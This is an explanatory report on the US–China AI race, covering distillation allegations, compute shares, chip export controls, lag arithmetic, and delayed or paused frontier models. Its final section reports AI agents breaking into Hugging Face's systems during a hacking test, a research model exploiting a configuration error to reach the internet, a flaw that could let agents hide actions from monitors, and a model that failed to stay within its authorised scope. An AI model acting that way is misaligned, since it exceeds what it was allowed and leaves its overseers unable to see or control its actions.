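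After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios accused the company of training the model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, which the NSA announced under a title accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reported that the agencies also called distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy.

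Beijing called the accusations unfounded, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. That reply does not address the narrower charge of unauthorised access. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that distillation is standard practice, but that the agencies accused Chinese firms of using unauthorised access to obtain restricted capabilities. She said the allegations were still contested.

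The most detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused and from a government with an interest in the outcome. Outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind Anthropic's figures. The alleged 16 million exchanges would be enough to matter, since DeepSeek used only a twentieth as many samples for its own distilled models, but the exchanges may have been shorter or less useful than those samples.

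The Decoder saw K3's weak hacking results as some support for the charge against Moonshot. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Claude's public answers would see few good examples of hacking. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot put less effort into it. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot released K3, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training, unless Moonshot had earlier access. Older Claude models could have contributed for longer.

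The public evidence does not establish that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that R1-Zero then learned from automatic checks of its answers. It acknowledged that the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly, but it denied adding such material on purpose. This account, too, comes from an interested party, and it does not cover the models of 2026. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers, perhaps a great deal, but the evidence does not show how far behind they would be without it.

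### Why copying is not enough to overtake

Suppose a follower copies everything the leader releases, d months later. If the leader improves by 14 ECI points a year, the follower trails by 14d/12 points and can pass the leader only if its own work adds more than that. The gap is 7 points with a six-month delay, 4.7 with four months and 1.2 with one month (illustrative, own arithmetic).

Faster copying makes overtaking easier, but copying alone cannot put a follower ahead while the leader keeps improving. The follower also needs better ideas or more compute. If the leader stopped improving, a follower could catch up by copying, and then even a small advance of its own would put it ahead.

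Much of the evidence is consistent with this. The White House conceded in its April memorandum that distilled models may not fully reproduce the originals and may look competitive only on some benchmarks, according to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*. DeepSeek concluded from its own experiments that further advances might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its more general abilities, though he co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

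A model distilled from several others could surpass all of them. Claude models have tended to be better at software and OpenAI's at mathematics, so a developer that copied both strengths could, in principle, beat both companies on a general index. It could also improve the distilled model further with reinforcement learning. But in three and a half years, no Chinese developer has taken the ECI record.

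Chinese developers produce original research. DeepSeek developed the GRPO training method, V3's compressed memory and V3's way of spreading work evenly among its "experts". Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model with GRPO, and the Allen Institute for AI used a modified version for Olmo 3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they have also used DeepSeek's methods. American laboratories can use any method DeepSeek publishes, and they may have more compute to use it with. Original work is more likely to change who leads if the follower keeps it secret, but Chinese developers have often published theirs.

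China has many AI developers, which gives it more chances to take the lead. As an illustration, if ten companies each had an independent 2% chance of a big enough breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 18%. But Chinese companies face the same chip restrictions, use many of the same methods and divide the country's compute among themselves, so the advantage of having many developers is probably smaller. Gul expects that different Chinese companies may overtake American ones in different fields, without any single company beating the leaders at everything. His example is ByteDance's Seedance, one of the most capable video generators. Such leads could be worth a lot of money without changing who has the best general model.

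### What fast following does to the prize

Leading is worth less if others can soon offer something similar for less money. UK AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Investors reacted to this kind of competition in early 2025, when, according to Gul, DeepSeek's success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

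Followers' models are not always cheaper. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). A leader can also cut its prices or sell a smaller model. Customers gain either way, but the leader earns less from each of them.

The worked example of two rivals competing for a prize of 100 assumed that the loser gets nothing. Suppose instead that the loser follows closely enough to keep L, and the winner gets W = 100 − L. With the same square-root satisfaction, the insurance gain becomes

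2p(1 − p)(√W − √L)²

where p is still the favourite's chance of winning.

| Loser's share without a deal | Gain in an even race | Gain at odds of 90 to 10 | Favourite rejects an even split above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 18 | p = 0.71 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.2 | p = 0.62 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.6 | p = 0.58 |
| 30 | 4.2 | 1.5 | p = 0.55 |

(The shares are illustrative, and the formula and results are own arithmetic.)

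If the loser keeps just a tenth of the prize, the insurance gain falls by 60% at any odds. Fast following shares some of the gains, so the rivals have less to insure. The favourite also turns down an equal split sooner, because losing is less bad. A deal can still help both sides, but the case for it weakens even if nobody's chance of leading has changed.

This applies to gains that a follower can still get a few months late, such as revenue from selling AI services. It may not apply to military power, or to a lead that the winner can make permanent before anyone catches up. If four to seven months is long enough for that, copying the model later does the loser little good, and the top row of the table still applies. The leader could also stop selling access to its best model, so that followers could no longer use its answers for distillation.

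Fast following could make the race safer or more dangerous. In the race model that Bova and colleagues used, the leader is less careful when its lead is smaller and more careful when enmity is lower. Fast following reduces the lead, but it may also reduce enmity by making losing less harmful. Halving both leaves safety unchanged, so the race becomes safer only if fast following reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

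## Who has the computing power, and what export controls change

To overtake the leader, a follower needs better ideas or more compute, and Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones. The central estimates give American companies at least five times as much. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China to keep that gap open, but it has changed the rules so often that the size of next year's gap depends partly on politics. (The leader here is still the developer or country with the best released model, and compute is evidence about who will be ahead next. Ratios, lags and conversions are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

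### How compute is divided between countries

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing speed. Nvidia sold the H100 in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, so it makes a convenient unit.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 large systems that came into use from 2019 onwards. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance in this dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and it includes each machine's location but not who rents it.

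The ratio also depends on the precision of the arithmetic being measured. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. The American lead was five to one in 16-bit arithmetic. It was nearly eight to one in H100-equivalents, which here are based on each chip's fastest low-precision arithmetic, with 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from chip sales and uses company accounts and analysts' estimates to work out who bought the chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had fallen over time.

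That 5% excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total of domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips at 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Estimate | What counts as Chinese | American share | Chinese share | Ratio |
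|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Large systems in China | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own officially | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Epoch AI, with its range for smuggling | The same, plus smuggled chips | 71% (five companies) | 6.5–13% | 5.5–11 |
| ChinaTalk, against Epoch AI's world total | All chips that Chinese companies can use | 71% (five companies) | 14% | about 5 |

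The first and last rows count different things, so their agreement is a coincidence. The last row also counts some chips twice. For example, Oracle rents AI chips to ByteDance, so the same chip can count as American by ownership and Chinese by use. Across ChinaTalk's interval, the ratio would range from about 3 to about 8.

Much less is known about individual Chinese companies. Epoch AI puts all Chinese owners into one category, so its data can't be used to compare, say, Moonshot with OpenAI. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, and their dataset captured only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In 2022, after earlier announcements had led to American sanctions, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the best-known list of supercomputers.

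### Spending, sites and electricity

Epoch AI puts capital spending in 2025 at about $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, though not all of it went to AI. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, planned to invest another $30–35 billion in 2026.

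The largest sites have grown as fast as spending. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, the largest site would have the equivalent of 500,000 H100s by June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had reached the equivalent of 510,000 H100s by March 2026.

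Electricity may stop this growth before money does, and Pilz and colleagues expect it to be the main constraint. If the trend continues, the leading site in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. All the world's AI chips together drew just over 10 gigawatts in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Developers can partly avoid the constraint by splitting a training run between several sites.

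China is short of chips rather than electricity. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used 1.9 gigawatts. At that rate, all the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate would need only about 3 gigawatts, or somewhat more if the chips are older and less efficient. Some of that compute is also outside China, so it doesn't use Chinese electricity. Ample electricity would help Chinese developers only if they could get many more chips.

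### How a compute deficit becomes a lag

Suppose the leader's training compute grows by a factor g each year, and the follower has 1/r of the leader's compute today. The leader had that amount t years ago, where gᵗ = r. Taking logarithms gives

lag in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

With a fivefold deficit and fivefold annual growth, the lag is exactly 12 months.

Better algorithms shorten the lag. If improvements that both sides share make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year. The follower still has a fifth as much, so the lag falls to ln(5)/ln(15) years, or 7.1 months.

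| Compute deficit | Compute grows 5x a year, algorithms unchanged | Compute grows 5x, shared algorithms add 3x | Compute grows 2x, shared algorithms add 3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.2 months | 4.9 months | 7.4 months |
| 5 times | 12.0 months | 7.1 months | 10.8 months |
| 8 times | 15.5 months | 9.2 months | 13.9 months |
| 14 times | 19.7 months | 11.7 months | 17.7 months |

The inputs are plausible but imprecise. Pilz and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010, so the factor of 5 is at the top of the range. Using 4 raises the central figure from 7.1 to 7.8 months. OpenAI's total compute has grown at a similar pace, about 17-fold in two years. The factor of 3 for algorithms is close to the minimum of 2.8 derived from GPT-4 and DeepSeek's V3.

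Growth may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. As the top laboratories take up more of the supply, they will find it harder to grow faster than chip production. When the leader grows slowly, the same deficit puts the follower more months behind, because the leader passed the follower's present level longer ago (see the last column of the table).

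The calculated lag of 7.1 months is close to the average Chinese lag of seven months, but this may be chance. Published estimates are consistent with computing deficits of between 3 and 14 times, which give lags of five to 12 months. The algorithms are also not fully shared. If Chinese developers used methods six months out of date, a fivefold deficit would give a lag of 9.6 months. Distillation shortens the lag, but the formula does not include it.

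National totals are also a poor guide to the compute available for training runs. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve its customers. A developer of open-weight models can leave some of that work to the people who download the models. As an illustration, if a Chinese developer put all its compute into research and training while an American rival with five times as much put in half, the deficit would shrink from fivefold to 2.5-fold, and the lag would shrink to about four months.

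The formula also predicts the performance of individual models poorly. Kimi K2.5, with about one-eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute, should have been 10.6 months behind GPT-5 but was only 5.7 months behind. Grok 4, with over seven times GPT-5's estimated compute, should have been more than eight months ahead but scored lower. The formula can help estimate how much a change in compute might matter, but it cannot predict which of two developers will have the better model.

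### The American controls, from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, introduced controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The control threshold was a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

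Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips faster than a set speed. Nvidia therefore slowed these connections on its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

BIS removed the connection test in October 2023, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. To stop buyers from combining many small chips instead, it added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists the new thresholds:

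| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | upper |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | lower |

BIS would normally refuse licences for China, and it applied the rule to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's processing power, and its TPP of around 2,300 was just under the 2,400 threshold. But the H20 has fast memory, and Pilz and colleagues note that on some tasks it runs trained models about as well as an H100.

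In December 2024 BIS restricted more chipmaking tools and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor and supplies it with data. These controls drew less attention than the bans on Nvidia's chips, but they now limit China's own chip production.

The Biden administration issued its last and broadest rule, the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025. It divided the world into three groups (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips without limit, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 49,000 H100s. The rule also covered the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to the law firm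 Wiley Rein's briefing *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

Companies would have had to comply with the rule from May 2025, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration also stopped sales of the H20 to China that spring, then allowed them again later in the year.

In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit. A rule of January 2026 replaced the usual refusal with case-by-case review and set several conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists:

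- Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that US customers received for domestic use.
- Exports could not reduce the supply available to American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chips passing through the United States on their way to China incurred a 25% tariff.

### China's limits on American chips

Beijing then became the main obstacle to H200 sales. In March 2026 it reportedly approved imports, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026), which suggested that China was torn between wanting the best hardware for its developers and customers for its own chipmakers. By November Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong,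 and several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

The chips in Hong Kong have more processing power than all the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI believes China bought officially from 2022 to 2025. Letting them in would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. With shared algorithms and American compute held fixed, that would cut China's lag from 7.1 to 6.3 months.

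On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and similar licensed chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied hardest for these sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile been renting the chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips because data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. The 2023 rule did not clearly forbid such rentals.

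A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the limit is well below the size of a serious training cluster.

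The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). BIS will judge applications case by case rather than ban such rentals outright. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

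In early December 2026, American policy still allows H200 sales to China, but neither Nvidia nor Beijing is willing to go ahead with them. It has never allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips there. Renting those chips abroad was the main legal way around the ban, and it is now closing.

### What the controls have done

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, until the first export controls. It puts Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 at 400,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of Nvidia's total. Smuggled chips would add another 2–9%. The controls have therefore sharply reduced China's share of Nvidia's output, although the share also fell because American companies have been buying many more chips.

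Evidence of chip smuggling to China comes from court cases, journalism and trade records. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting at least $500 million of Nvidia servers to China. In September Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling is higher than those of ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, but Epoch AI finds that each estimate lies within the others' margins of error.

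A recent study found numerical patterns in the parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* (2026). The patterns don't prove that chips were smuggled, because a model trained on Blackwell chips in a rented data centre in Malaysia would presumably have them too.

Developers can still use the chips they bought before each new restriction. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Huawei is also using up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But if the leader's compute grows fourfold or fivefold a year, a stockpile that matches it today will be only a fourth or a fifth of it in 12 months.

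ChinaTalk attributes most of China's compute to domestic chips and rentals abroad. As an illustration, if 1 million of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents were rented and the November rule removed them all, the American compute advantage would rise from 5 to 7.8 times and China's lag would grow from 7.1 to 9.1 months.

The investment bank Jefferies expected the November rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At Epoch AI's figures of at most $50,000 for each Blackwell chip and 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that money would buy at least 2.2 to 3.1 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as China has now. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue because it has a long queue of other buyers. If it is right, American companies will get many of the chips that China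 would have bought, which will widen the gap further.

In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new compute in China, at least on paper. This reflects the fall in Nvidia's sales there more than Huawei's strength. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's production is limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

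As Chinese memory production grows towards 2030, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will become a bigger problem than memory supply. Epoch AI expects the chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's, because export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced manufacturing processes. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so a Chinese cluster may perform below its specifications.

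**What Chinese companies report.** Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Z.ai's reported delays also suggest a setback. Chinese companies have reason to complain about controls they want Washington to lift, but they also have reason to reassure investors, so an admission like Lau's deserves some weight.

### Do the controls preserve the lead or help Huawei?

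Supporters of the controls can point to nearly all the evidence above. China's share of the world's compute has fallen, its largest chipmaker cannot make up the difference, and its companies say the latest rule hurts them. In late November, CNBC reported that tighter access to Nvidia's chips, together with the measures against distillation, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

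Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huang argued for years that keeping American companies out would benefit their Chinese competitors, and BIS adopted part of this reasoning when it allowed H200 sales. The Chinese analysts Tao interviewed accept that tighter controls could limit access to the most advanced computing power, but they expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to domestic chips. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one at the frontier, so domestic chips may suffice for much of that market.

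Beijing restricted H200 imports even after Washington allowed them, which weakens the argument for selling China more chips. If China promotes domestic substitutes whether or not American chips are available, withholding those chips does less to cause this than Huang implied. However, the controls may have originally persuaded Beijing that it could not depend on American suppliers.

The two sides also assume different timelines. Replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones will take years, and Epoch AI does not expect it to close the gap by 2030. If the rivals divide the gains of advanced AI before then, the controls mostly help the United States. But if the race lasts well into the 2030s, a large, independent Chinese chip industry could matter more than a few extra months of American lead in 2027.

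The measured lag provides little evidence for either side. It stayed at around five to seven months through 2025 and most of 2026, even as China's share of the world's chips fell. Better algorithms, distillation and rented chips may have offset the loss. The lag may also respond slowly, because today's models reflect the compute their developers had months ago.

### Could politics or a crisis change the ranking of countries?

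American policy on the diffusion rule, the H20, the H200 and rented chips changed direction in less than two years, and it could change again. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had asked Congress for the power to control it. A data-centre operator could use both facts to challenge the rule in court.

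China could also bargain for relief. It threatened countermeasures in November, when its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Xi and Trump met on friendly terms that week. But there is pressure in Washington for tighter controls. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised them if officials confirm that the most advanced chips have reached China, and a senior Republican expects the next Congress to support legislation, which would be harder to reverse than a rule.

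Even a large reversal of export controls would probably leave the United States ahead in compute. If Washington extended the January 2026 conditions to Nvidia's newest chips, Chinese companies could buy at most half as many as American customers. If Beijing let them buy that maximum, the American advantage would fall towards two to one, because compute grows so fast that recent purchases soon make up most of the stock. With shared algorithms, that advantage amounts to a lead of about three months. Across the plausible range of policies, China would therefore lag by roughly three to nine months.

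A crisis over Taiwan is the more drastic possibility. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 there, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. A war or blockade could halt most of the growth in American compute while leaving Huawei's factories running.

But the chips already in data centres would keep working. For illustration, if American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need 2.3 years to close a fivefold gap, or four years if its compute grew by 50% a year. China would struggle to grow even that fast, because the same crisis would cut off most of the chips it now imports, smuggles or rents. A short crisis would slow both countries but leave the United States ahead. A long one is the clearest way for China to take the lead in compute, though it might also end any prospect of a bargain.

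China could instead lead with less compute. To offset a fivefold deficit, its developers would have to use their chips five times as efficiently as Americans do. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that advantage equals about 18 months of progress, which they would have to keep secret. The compute gap makes a Chinese lead unlikely in the next year or two. However, Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 show that compute alone does not determine who leads.

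### Who can lead within the United States

Compute is also concentrated within the United States. The five largest owners increased their share of the world total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI calculates. The laboratories that use the chips are closer together:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Lag behind OpenAI from compute alone |
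|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.4 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.7 months |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.5 months |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.6 months |

(The lags use shared algorithms and effective compute that grows 15-fold a year.)

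OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are within two months of one another, about the usual margin between successive record-holders on the ECI. That gap is too small to show which lab leads. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025, but it took the ECI record in June 2026.

A newcomer faces a much higher barrier. To match Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, it would need nearly half a million Blackwell chips, costing up to $24 billion at Epoch AI's prices. It could rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but mostly from companies that have their own models or are already committed to an established laboratory. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

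These owners could influence who leads. Google supplies compute to Anthropic, one of its competitors. Google owns about three times as much compute as DeepMind uses, and giving DeepMind all of it would move the laboratory ahead by about five months. Google is unlikely to do this, because it needs chips for its other products and earns money by renting them out. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which brings in revenue but strengthens two laboratories that are already ahead of its own.

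## Unreleased models, pauses and AI-assisted research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are so close in compute that the timing of a single release can decide which of them appears to lead. Laboratories use new models internally before customers can, and in 2026 security failures and a government order lengthened some of these delays. Here, the leader is the laboratory with the most capable working model, whether or not anyone outside can use it. (Counts of days, conversions and worked examples are own arithmetic unless a source is named.)

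### Models in use before release

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, on 7 April, according to the notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*. Even then, only selected partners could use the model. OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra by 7 August, when OpenAI paused internal work with it that did not meet new security rules.

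| Model | Internal use | First outside users | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | from 24 February | 7 April, 42 days later | none; Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, followed on 9 June, after 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | by 7 August | 3 September, at least 27 days later | planned for the days after 3 September |

These delays distorted the public ranking. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, Anthropic's best released model on the ECI, Opus 4.7, was 5.8 points behind, or about five months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic's Fable 5 took the record 47 days later. Anthropic is unlikely to have made up five months in seven weeks, and much of the improvement was probably already in the model its staff had been using since February.

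In August the positions were reversed. Fable 5 held the record for released models while OpenAI was working with Astra, which scored 3.5 points more when it came out. But Anthropic was presumably using Fable 5.1 by then, and the August version of Astra may have been weaker than the one OpenAI later sold, so outsiders cannot tell which company was ahead.

If both laboratories wait equally long before releasing a model, the delays cancel out. Suppose that both improve by 14 points a year, and that A and B use their models for dA and dB months before release. A's true lead is then

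released lead + 14 × (dA − dB) / 12

In an illustrative case, a delay of 3.5 months for A and one month for B adds 2.9 points to A's lead. That is more than the 2.0-point median margin by which new models have taken the record.

Laboratories also restrict parts of the models they do release. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and only trusted partners get the less restricted Mythos 5. The news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 may hand sensitive requests to the older Opus 4.8, so tests of Fable 5 on such requests partly measure its safeguards. The hacking scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from a special-access version, not the one most customers get.

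Laboratories usually begin developing the next generation of models before they release the current one. On 28 August, six days before Astra's release, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of the model.

Anthropic and OpenAI now check a new model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff may use it. Anthropic first did this with Mythos Preview, in a 24-hour review. OpenAI required a similar evaluation of Astra before internal use. If laboratories published the dates of these checks, outsiders could measure leads from a model's first internal use instead of from its release.

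### Pauses and the Fable 5 suspension

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of a broad way to do so.

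The government first allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Such testing gives Washington information that Beijing does not have about unreleased American models.

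Fable 5 kept its ECI record during the 19 days when customers could not use it. If those days count instead for GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model still available, OpenAI's share of time in the lead over the year to 3 September rises from 70% to 75% and Anthropic's falls from 24% to 18%. The lead also changes hands two more times without either company having improved a model.

OpenAI's delays began in July, when AI agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks and delayed its largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. It also stopped its research models from running code or using internet tools, then allowed this again in stages. OpenAI said meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

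Even a short delay can change the record of who led. If the pause delayed Astra's release by two weeks, the model would otherwise have come out on 20 August, and Anthropic would have led for 72 days instead of 86. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, would never have held the top score.

In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

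In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

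OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, after Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had taken the ECI record.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise tasks. It still released Fable 5.1 the next day and Fable 5.2 in November.

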